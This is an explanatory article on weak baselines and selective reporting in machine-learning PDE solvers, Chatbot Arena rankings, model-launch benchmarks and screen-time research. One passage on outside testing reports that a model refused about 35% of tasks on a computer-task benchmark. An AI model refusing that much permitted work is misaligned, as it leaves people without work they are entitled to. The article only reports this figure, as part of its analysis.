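A reported speedup means little without knowing how accurate both methods were. In two dimensions, a grid with 64 points on each side has a sixteenth as many points as one with 256, and the solver can usually take time steps four times as long. It then does about 1/64 of the work, so the same solver can run about 64 times faster on the coarser grid, but with less accuracy. If a network has the same error as the solver on the coarse grid, its speed should be compared with the solver's speed on that grid.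 The choice of solver also matters, because one standard method can be hundreds of times faster than another on the same problem.

### Two rules for a fair comparison

Nick McGreivy ran into this problem as a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he recounts hoping that neural networks would speed up his laboratory's simulations, then finding that most of their advantage disappeared when he compared them with better solvers. For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), he and his adviser looked for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed, or some stand-in for speed, with a standard solver's.

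They searched the publications of researchers they knew worked on the subject, adding the co-authors of each qualifying article to their list of researchers until it had 258 names. They also checked everything that cited two key articles. The search ended on 1 April 2023 and produced 358 candidate articles, of which 82 qualified. Of these, 76 claimed that their method beat a standard solver, four reported that it lost to one, and two reported similar or mixed results. The review left out weather and climate models, as well as physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach that specialists already knew was slower than standard solvers on such problems.

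McGreivy and Hakim judged each of the 76 winning claims by two rules:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime. In practice, this means coarsening the solver's grid until its error matches the network's, or showing that any coarser grid would make the solver less accurate than the network.
2. Compare with an efficient standard method for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule. According to the entries for each article, 35 broke only the first, 19 broke only the second and six broke both. Two more were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The largest speed-up claimed in those 14 was four to five times, compared with up to a million times in the other articles.

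McGreivy scored the articles himself, and Hakim had helped to develop one of the solvers they treated as a strong baseline, so an independent second scorer would have been useful. But they passed an article on a rule whenever they were unsure, and they wrote to every article's authors. Fifteen people replied, six of them to disagree, and the replies led to seven changes. If an article broke a rule, its published comparison can't establish whether the network was faster or slower.

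### A thousand times faster, or seven

Li and colleagues broke the first rule. On a 256 × 256 grid, their network took 0.005 seconds to predict a flow and the solver took 2.2 seconds, a ratio of 440. But the solver was producing the reference answer, and the network's prediction had some error relative to it.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison with a solver that divides the square into 7 × 7 cells and describes the flow within each cell with a curved surface. That takes 8 numbers per cell, or 392 in total, compared with 65,536 points on the original grid. At similar accuracy, the network on a graphics processor was 7 times faster than this solver on a laptop. If the network still took 0.005 seconds, the solver took about 0.035 seconds.

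Neither ratio includes the cost of creating the network. If C is the time needed to generate the training data and train the network, t is the solver's time per problem and s is the network's speed-up, the network starts to save time after

N = C / (t(1 − 1/s))

problems. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, apply the same idea to an example from Li and colleagues' article, which needed 30,000 predictions. Data generation and training took about 12 hours. With t = 2.2 seconds and s = 440, the break-even point is about 20,000 problems. The whole job took about 12 hours with the network and 18 with the solver, so a speed-up of 440 became one of 1.5.

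Even that advantage would probably disappear with the faster solver. If it could also solve each problem here in 0.035 seconds with sufficient accuracy, all 30,000 solutions would take about 18 minutes on a laptop, and the network would break even only after 1.4 million problems.

McGreivy and Hakim reran comparisons from ten articles, mostly highly cited ones. The table gives five of the results.

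| Problem | Published claim for the network | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (Li and colleagues) | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional turbulence | 40–80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | up to 1,000 times faster | about 10 times slower |
| Advection, the transport of a substance by a flow | 24 times faster | about 10 times slower |
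| Poisson's equation, which gives the pressure in many flows | 2–3 times faster | about 1,000 times slower |

The stronger solver beat the network in seven of the ten cases. These were mainly one- and two-dimensional problems in simple shapes, where standard solvers do especially well, so the same proportion may not hold for the other articles.

The Poisson example shows that researchers can choose a weak baseline in good faith. The researchers compared the methods at equal accuracy, tried several settings of a standard software package and kept the fastest. The fastest setting used multigrid, which works on coarse and fine grids in turn and is usually the best choice for large problems. On a 256 × 256 grid, though, it took almost 20 seconds, while McGreivy and Hakim solved the equations directly in 12 milliseconds.

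### Selective reporting

The review also found signs that researchers had reported results selectively. Six articles gave runtimes for some of their equations but not for others. Three compared the network with a strong solver in the main text or an appendix and with a weaker one in the abstract. In one of these, the abstract described the new method as similar to or better than a well-known scheme, but a newer version of that scheme beat both on at least five of the six test problems.

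Researchers can also choose a flattering measure. Another article reported that a plasma solver needed about 25% fewer steps with a network. Its first author told McGreivy and Hakim privately that the total runtime was significantly longer.

To see how often researchers omit unfavourable comparisons, McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 articles on physics-informed networks. The researchers must have known that their method was slower, because they had run a standard solver to check its accuracy. Only five of the articles mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, and only seven mentioned them anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 mentioned them in the abstract. Part of this difference may be innocent, since researchers may see no need to say that these networks are slow if specialists already know it. A newcomer reading the articles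 would still get the wrong impression of the networks' speed.

In a broader sample of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative ones, and none gave only negative ones. The count omits failed projects that nobody wrote up. McGreivy admits, for example, that when physics-informed networks failed on his plasma equations, he presented a poster at an obscure conference and published nothing.

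### Older cases in computing and medicine

Computer scientists were joking about such comparisons by 1991, when David Bailey published a list of twelve ways to "fool the masses" with performance results from parallel computers. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) is a sequel that includes leaving out simple competing models and tuning one's own model while running the others on default settings.

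In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on text search. Dozens of articles reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, on shared test collections. But the baselines were often worse than the median system from the original competitions on those collections, and there was little sign that search had improved over the decade. A series of 10% gains should add up to a large one, but not if each new article measures its gain against a poor baseline.

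Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found something similar in 2019 for recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They could reproduce only seven of 18 recent neural methods with reasonable effort, and simple, well-tuned methods often beat six of those seven. Weak baselines can spread without anyone meaning to mislead. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley explain in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2023) that researchers reuse the experimental design of earlier articles, including its weak baselines, and tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

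Drug companies face the same choice when they test their product against a competitor's instead of a placebo. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, depending on which company paid for the trial. Heres and colleagues pointed to choices that could bias a trial, such as the dose of the rival drug and which patients were admitted.

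### Reasons for weak baselines, and merits besides speed

A strong baseline takes work to find because the fastest solver depends on the equation, its parameters and the programming. McGreivy and Hakim say that even people with years of experience find it hard to predict, and specialists in numerical methods publish few direct speed comparisons for outsiders to consult. This is a fair excuse for breaking the second rule. It doesn't excuse breaking the first, because anyone who has generated training data with a solver can run it again on a coarser grid.

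Incentives explain some of the rest. Reviewers reward new ideas and good results, so a researcher who spends a month improving the rival method will probably have a less publishable article. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that journals accept studies before anyone knows the results, as with preregistration, and that they not reject articles for failing to beat a baseline.

A neural network may also be useful for reasons other than speed. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) grants that neural methods need only data, whereas a standard solver needs the equation. McGreivy acknowledges that AI has been up to 20% more accurate than physics-based models in weather forecasting. These are good reasons to use neural networks, but they don't support a claim that the networks are a thousand times faster.

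Johannes Brandstetter, a professor in Linz and co-founder of a company that sells AI-driven simulations, argues that networks may do better on complex industrial problems than on the simple ones in the review. This is plausible, because very fast specialised solvers are less common for industrial problems. He has a commercial interest in being right, and one of his articles was among the ten that McGreivy and Hakim reran. But he and his co-authors posted a new version after hearing from them, and his reply, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), appeared in the same journal as the review.

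### Comparisons since the review

The most careful recent test, *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026; a different Huang), partly supports both sides. It compared one type of network with suitable standard solvers on three problems, and plotted the amount of computation against error instead of reporting a single ratio.

For a two-dimensional flow much like Li and colleagues', the network was roughly ten times faster than the solver at low to moderate accuracy, whether both ran on ordinary processors or both on graphics processors. That is close to McGreivy and Hakim's figure of seven. For water seeping through porous rock, the network was slightly faster than the solver on an ordinary processor, and running the network on a graphics processor made it about ten times faster still. The solver ran only on a single ordinary core.

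The third problem was to predict the air pressure on the surface of a car. The network's average error was about 12%, and the solver needed 31 minutes on 256 processor cores to reach the same accuracy. The solver was OpenFOAM, a general-purpose package that McGreivy and Hakim regard as slow. Car makers use such software, so the result is relevant to them and looks like the kind of industrial success that Brandstetter predicted, but it doesn't show that the network beats the best available method.

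When Huang and Stuart required high accuracy, the standard solvers performed better on all three problems. On the porous-rock problem, doubling the training data from 4,000 to 8,000 examples cut the network's error only from 0.56% to 0.49%, whereas a solver can keep improving with a finer grid.

Huang and Stuart deliberately left out training time, so their results apply to someone who already has a trained network and will use it indefinitely. Huang and colleagues included training time for a similar porous-rock problem and found that a network with an error below 1% saved time only after more than 30,000 queries. They also show that results depend heavily on the choice of *benchmark*, a shared set of test problems. Li and colleagues' type of network beat a rival design, U-Net, on every task in one benchmark, 43% of the tasks in a second and 20% in a third. None of the benchmarks they reviewed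 combined strong standard solvers, simplified physical models and tests on unfamiliar conditions.

Some researchers now publish the unfavourable numbers themselves. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) includes a table comparing the solver and the network on ten tasks, though not at matched accuracy. The solver is up to 36 times faster on the lightest, and the network is 3 times faster on the heaviest. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports a negative result and cites the 79% figure.

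Papers still report large speed-ups, sometimes with better disclosure. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) reports that a network on a graphics processor ran 734 times as fast as a solver on an ordinary one, and 72 times as fast when both ran on the same processor. It adds that people who run such simulations at scale would typically use faster solvers. A reader who sees only the 734 would miss that a factor of about ten comes from the hardware and how the solver runs.

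Neural networks can also be the weak baseline. *PDE-SHARP* (2025) compares conventional solvers written by language models with previously published results for neural networks. The researchers acknowledge that they debugged their solvers extensively and selected them from several attempts, but gave the networks no comparable treatment.

These examples don't tell us whether weak baselines have become less common overall. That would require repeating McGreivy and Hakim's count on newer articles.

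### Checks for a reader

A reader can check many claims of improvement without rerunning anything:

1. Find the name of the rival method and ask whether a specialist would choose it for this problem. If the article doesn't justify the choice, look for one by people who work on the rival.
2. Look for the accuracy of both methods next to their speeds. A graph of cost against error is best. If the rival's error is zero because it supplied the correct answers, the comparison breaks the first rule.
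3. Compare the abstract with the tables and appendices. The strongest rival there should be the one in the abstract, and every problem with an accuracy result should also have a runtime.
4. Check that both methods had similar hardware and tuning. Scores copied from an older article usually mean that nobody tuned the rival for this test.
5. Add the cost of data and training, and work out how many uses it would take to recover it.
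6. Compare the new result with the best older result on the same test, including results that the article doesn't cite. Armstrong and colleagues exposed ten years of weak baselines in text search this way.

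## Chatbot Arena and model launches: reporting the best result

Developers of AI models may be able to choose which of their own results to publish even on a public leaderboard, where they can't choose a weak rival for comparison because everyone competes against the same models.

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and became the best-known ranking of AI chatbots. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score R. The probability that A beats B is then

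P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 points ahead of C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. This works only if the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how people judge that model.

### Twenty-seven private versions

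*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The researchers collected random battles from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their owners. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March, just before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten. Academic labs had none, and the researchers suspect that Arena told only certain developers about private testing.

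Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began investigating because Arena seemed to be showing one of their models to too few visitors. They never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they can't say how much Meta gained.

At the Llama 4 launch in April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking on Arena. That ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when it was later ranked. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer and that they were updating their rules.

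To measure the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

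### How much the best of N gains

The gap between the identical copies was ordinary chance. Their scores had 95% margins of about ±21 points, or a standard deviation of about 11. With that much uncertainty, the scores of two identical models will differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time.

Suppose a developer submits N identical copies of a model and publishes the highest score. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the published score will exceed the true one by c_N × σ on average, where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

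| Copies tested | c_N | Average gain in points if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few copies. A model with a real lead of 22 points would win only 53% of its battles, but on a crowded leaderboard a false lead of that size can raise a model several places.

A developer's versions usually differ, so the winner may really be better than the others. If their true scores vary with standard deviation τ, the highest observed score will be on average

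c_N × √(τ² + σ²)

above the average version. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. The rest is luck, which would disappear in a new test (regression to the mean). With 27 versions and both standard deviations at 11, the winner would score 31 points above average and deserve about half of that.

Singh and colleagues also simulated a family of versions whose true scores averaged 1200. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in the main text, but about 100 points from testing ten in a summary. These figures conflict because the gain should increase with the number of versions. Even 50 points is more than luck alone would produce with the margins of error from the live test. With those margins, the standard deviation of the versions' true scores (τ) would have to be about 24, and more than four fifths of the gain would be real. So the simulation may mostly show that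 a developer who can test many versions will find one that Arena's visitors like.

That is still unfair to a rival who can submit only one version. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several versions. Private tests also give developers visitors' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

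### Arena's reply

Ion Stoica, one of Arena's founders, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Arena argued that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that it had not treated a developer unfairly just because another chose to run more tests. This reply is weak if some developers did not know they could test several versions privately.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena objected that showing scores for unreleased models made no sense because the public could not test them. That is a reason to leave those models out of the ranking, but Arena could still print "best of 27" beside the winner's score. It could also discard the private votes and score the chosen version only on new ones, which would remove the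 effect of luck in private testing. If Arena keeps the private votes, that effect shrinks as new votes arrive. When private votes make up a fifth of the total, about a fifth of the effect remains. Arena did say it would change how it chooses models for battles, which Singh and colleagues had also criticized.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

A developer with only one model can still choose among test setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many moves it takes compared with people. It also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that controls its input and memory.

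In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with a harness adapted for Anthropic's models.

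| What someone compares | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both with the standard harness | 70.3% | 79% |
| The highest listed score for each | 100% | 97.72% |
| OpenAI's adapted score, Anthropic's standard score | 100% | 79% |

Fable is ahead in the first comparison and Astra in the second, and both comparisons are reasonable. The third makes Astra's lead look much larger because it mixes two setups.

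ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published at an earlier launch in September, describes the two setups. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize promised to label both kinds of score on its leaderboard, but its simpler results list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness beside each score. That list shows 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, which came from the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, which came from the adapter. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared the 7.78% with the 99.95%.

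ARC Prize had published twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra, covering six levels of reasoning effort with both the standard harness and the adapter. They ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the 99.9%. This was the best of the six adapter scores, which averaged 98.3%. It came from the third-highest effort level, and the two higher levels scored slightly less, so some of its lead was probably luck. Reporting the best adapter score instead of the average added less than two points, whereas using the adapter instead of the standard harness raised the best score by 37 points.

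OpenAI has a good case for the adapter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations instead. With those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The higher score is the better guide for customers who will use the model with these settings.

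ARC Prize answered that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, The Decoder reports. But a shared setup can suit some models better than others. One dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features Anthropic's already had. By September ARC Prize was reporting both scores, one to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well each performs with the tools its developer designed.

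Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a harness in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program describing each game's rules and tested it against what happened in the game. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher score. This rule can raise the total but not lower it. They disclose the rule, so readers can tell that the 99% combines two models' results and includes second attempts at low-scoring games.

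### What a launch table leaves out

When a company announces a model, it chooses the benchmarks, rival models and settings for the comparison. Mowshowitz calls the graphs in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 "somewhat selected". In most of them, OpenAI's models match the top scores of Anthropic's models at a much lower price. The price difference looks most extreme in the first graph because it includes Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, a setting he sees no reason to use there. Some graphs show only OpenAI's models.

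A missing benchmark is harder to notice. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work. The omission matters because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by economically valuable work. But OpenAI may not have run the test, so the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. Companies also publish some unflattering results. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's older Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.2 on a few of the official benchmarks.

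The choice of benchmark can change how close competing models look. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared the scores of 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The five best programming models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores on GPQA Diamond spanned 9.1 points. A company whose model came last of the five in science could truthfully describe it as level with the leaders in programming.

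Companies also have different strengths. Amin fitted a line that predicts a model's science score from its programming score. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's 6.9 points below it, so a table of programming tests will tend to favor Anthropic and a table of science tests Google. The two scores are strongly correlated (0.72), however, which limits these differences, and several companies contributed only one model.

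Outsiders usually can't count how often companies drop a bad result, because only the company knows which tests it ran. Research on forecasting shows how much selective reporting could change a method's apparent rank. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Luis Roque and colleagues ran a range of forecasting methods on many datasets, then examined what a researcher could claim by reporting only a few. With four well-chosen datasets, the number most studies use, 46% of the methods could each be made to look the best, and 77% could be placed in the top three. Newer methods based on neural networks were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than classical ones.

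A researcher with results on 20 datasets can pick four of them in 4,845 ways, and needs only one combination in which the favoured method wins. Roque and colleagues measured the opportunity for this kind of selection, not how many researchers had used it. A few datasets can also make the wrong method look best when nobody has deliberately selected them. Roque and colleagues found that testing on six datasets instead of three reduced that risk by about 40%.

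Some selection is unavoidable, because there are far more benchmarks than a launch table can hold. A company can choose fairly by using a rule that doesn't depend on the scores, such as repeating every test from its previous launch.

### Fixed tests, outside testers and full disclosure

A fixed set of tests prevents a company from dropping the ones its new model fails, but it also keeps bad tests in use. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent found a major fault in 25.7% of them, such as a wrong answer key or instructions that nobody could follow. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and another programming test by nearly 10% and changed how some models ranked.

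The agent was sometimes wrong too. On one benchmark, only 58% of its findings clearly matched faults that the maintainers had fixed independently, although the maintainers' list of fixes was incomplete. A benchmark's owner has good reason to repair faulty tasks, but a developer who removes "faulty" tasks after seeing the scores has another way to choose a result.

Outside testers have less reason to overstate a model's performance, but they depend on its developer for access. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize refused to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed ARC Prize's private questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the system switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with its rivals both on the tasks it completed alone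 and on those where Opus helped. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an ARC-AGI-3 score at only one effort level because the testing window was too short to test others. Most published scores for leading models come from their developers, and Amin finds that independent checks arrive weeks to months after a release.

Error bars help with small differences between models. They would have warned a reader not to trust the 17 points between Cohere's identical copies. But an ordinary error bar assumes that nobody picked the score for being high. When a developer publishes the best of 27 identical copies, the chance that the whole 95% interval lies above the true score is

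1 − 0.975^27 ≈ 50%,

instead of the usual 2.5%. A reader can correct for this only by knowing that there were 27.

Arena could disclose that number because it runs the voting and knows how many versions each developer has submitted. With most other benchmarks, developers can run the test on their own computers as often as they like, so everyone else has to rely on what the developers report about how many versions and settings they tried.

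## Teenagers' screen use and well-being: running every defensible analysis

Anyone with access to a large survey can run the analyses that earlier researchers left out. Psychologists have done this with the same surveys of teenagers and still disagree about screens. In 2017, Jean Twenge and colleagues used two American surveys to argue that screen time was a likely reason for teenagers' falling well-being. Two years later, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University reanalysed those surveys along with a British one. They found that the link between screen use and well-being was about as weak as the link between eating potatoes and well-being.

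Both sides could quote true results from the British survey alone. That survey, the Millennium Cohort Study, follows children born around 2000. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, analysed its answers from 2015. Compared with teenagers who used no social media, those who used it for seven or more hours a day had 2.72 times the odds of depressive symptoms but only 0.49 times the odds of emotional and behavioural difficulties. The teenagers answered the questions about depression themselves, while their parents answered those about difficulties. Averaging the two results on a logarithmic scale, as statisticians usually do with odds, gives 1.15, which is close to no difference. None of these numbers measures the effect of social media on teenagers, because unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time on it.

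### Running all the combinations

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed that researchers in this position do a *multiverse analysis*, in which they list the reasonable options at each step, run every combination that makes sense, and report all the results.

Their demonstration uses the study of voting and the menstrual cycle that Gelman and Loken had criticised. In its first sample, of 275 women, Kristina Durante and colleagues had reported that fertility affected religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues found five choices behind that number:

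1. which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options)
2. how to estimate the start of the next period (two options)
3. which women count as single (three options)
4. whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options)
5. whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

Multiplying these gives 180 combinations, but 60 of them are inconsistent. For example, an analyst who excludes women based on their reported cycle length should not then use a calculated length to predict their next period. Of the remaining 120 analyses, seven gave p < 0.05. If fertility had no effect, we would expect about six.

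Most of the alternative options came from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so she could hardly call them unreasonable.

The results for a second sample, of 502 women, were less clear. Between 42% and 57% of the 210 analyses were significant for religiosity, social attitudes, voting and donations. For social attitudes, most of the disagreement came from one survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant when the analyst counted these women as single, and never when the analyst counted them as having partners. Steegen and colleagues concluded that researchers should ask a better question next time. An unambiguous question would have reduced the number of possible analyses of the first sample from 120 to 40.

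Preregistration would not have revealed this, because readers would still have seen only one combination and could not have known whether the others gave similar results.

### Sorting the results and testing the curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a closely related method, specification curve analysis, at about the same time (*Specification curve analysis*, 2020). The method adds a standard graph and a significance test for the results as a whole.

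Suppose researchers survey 400 teenagers at a school to find out whether technology use goes with lower well-being. Either the teenager or a parent can rate well-being. The activity can be television, social media or messaging, and the time spent on it can come from the teenager's estimate or from phone records. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, but two are impossible because phones don't record television time. The table gives invented correlations for the other ten, from the most negative to the most positive.

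| Correlation | Activity | Source of time | Who rated well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | Social media | Estimate | Teenager |
| −0.12 | Social media | Phone | Teenager |
| −0.08 | Messaging | Estimate | Teenager |
| −0.06 | Television | Estimate | Teenager |
| −0.04 | Social media | Estimate | Parent |
| −0.02 | Messaging | Phone | Teenager |
| −0.01 | Social media | Phone | Parent |
| +0.01 | Television | Estimate | Parent |
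| +0.03 | Messaging | Estimate | Parent |
| +0.05 | Messaging | Phone | Parent |

A specification curve plots the first column as a rising line of points, with marks under each point showing which options produced it. Here the median is −0.03, and only the first two correlations are individually significant. The marks would show that the correlations differ most by who rated well-being, with a median of −0.08 for teenagers' ratings and +0.01 for parents'.

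The ten correlations come from the same 400 teenagers, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence. To test them together, the researchers need to know what curves look like when technology use and well-being are unrelated. They can create such data by subtracting from each teenager's well-being, y, the part that a regression attributes to technology use, x:

y* = y − βx,

where β is the estimated slope. They then draw 400 teenagers at random from the altered data, allowing repeats, run all ten analyses and note the median. They do this 500 times. If 190 of the 500 medians are at least as far from zero as −0.03, the p-value for the whole curve is 190/500, or 0.38. They can run the same test on the number of results that point in the commonest direction, or on the number that are also significant.

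The test of the median gives no evidence that it differs from zero (p = 0.38). But the correlation of −0.20 has a p-value below 0.0001, which stays below 0.001 after multiplying by ten to allow for the ten analyses. This survey therefore provides good evidence that teenagers who report using social media a lot also report feeling worse. The test of the median does not detect this association because it assesses all ten analyses together.

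Simonsohn and colleagues first tried the method on a study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Most gave an effect in the same direction as the original study, but few of the results were statistically significant, and taken together they were consistent with names having no effect.

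### 604 million ways to analyse one survey

Orben and Przybylski applied the method to 355,358 teenagers in three surveys. *Improving Transparency*, a version of the study from Orben's doctoral thesis, explains why there were so many possible analyses. The British survey had 24 well-being questions for teenagers and 25 for their parents or other carers. Researchers in this field often average whichever questions they like, so Orben allowed any selection from either list, which gives 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2, or about 50 million, measures of well-being. Combining each of these with six measures of technology use, and with either all or none of a set of control variables, gives 603,979,752 possible analyses. She ran 20,004 of them, partly chosen at random.

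The associations in the table are standardised, so a value of −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation above the mean have an average well-being score about a thirtieth of a standard deviation below the mean.

| Survey | Possible analyses | Median association | Median for one type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | −0.071 (electronic devices) |
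| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 (social media) |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 603,979,752 | −0.032 | −0.056 (social media) |

In each survey, none of the 500 curves from data with no effect had a median as large as the real curve's. The association is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too small to matter. With 62,000 teenagers, the typical number in the first survey, even a correlation of 0.008 is statistically significant.

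The finding that reached the public was the size of the link, as in the University of Oxford's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019). The 0.4% is the share of the variation in teenagers' well-being that technology use accounts for statistically. "At most" is misleading, because 0.4% is the highest of the three surveys' medians and many individual analyses gave more. In the British survey, the median share was 0.8% with the teenagers' own answers and 0.9% for social media alone. These shares are still small, but the headline implies that no analysis gave more than 0.4%.

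The medians also hide some disagreement. With the carers' answers, the median association was almost exactly zero, but the median share of variation explained was 0.3%, which corresponds to an association of about 0.055, positive or negative. Positive and negative associations probably cancelled out in the first median, but they couldn't in the second because a share of variation is never negative.

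### Potatoes, binge drinking and heroin

To show how small these associations were, Orben ran the same analyses for other things the teenagers reported. In the first American survey, well-being's link with eating potatoes was 0.86 times as strong as its link with technology use, and its link with being bullied was 4.3 times as strong. In the British survey, its link with wearing glasses was 1.45 times as strong as its link with technology use.

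Comparing screens with potatoes is a choice of baseline, and the same results support a very different headline. In the British survey, technology use had about the same association with low well-being as binge drinking (1.02 times as strong), smoking marijuana (1.14) and having been arrested (0.96). A headline based on these comparisons would not reassure readers. Orben reported all of them, but the potato comparison became famous.

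According to the blog post *Question: Are we underestimating digital media harm?*, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* that social media mattered more for girls' well-being than heroin did. This comparison is as misleading as the one with potatoes. Very few teenagers take heroin, so it can explain only a tiny share of the differences in teenagers' well-being, however much it harms those few.

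Their main argument was better. As Jonathan Haidt summarises it in After Babel's *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023), Orben and Przybylski had made six defensible choices that together hid a larger association. One was to report on all digital technology, including television, although their own results showed a link two to six times as strong for social media. Another was to analyse boys and girls together, although many studies had found a stronger link in girls.

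In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two other researchers ran the specification curves again on the same surveys. They reproduced the original results, equivalent to correlations below 0.05, when they used the original choices. When they looked only at girls and social media, the correlation was about 0.20.

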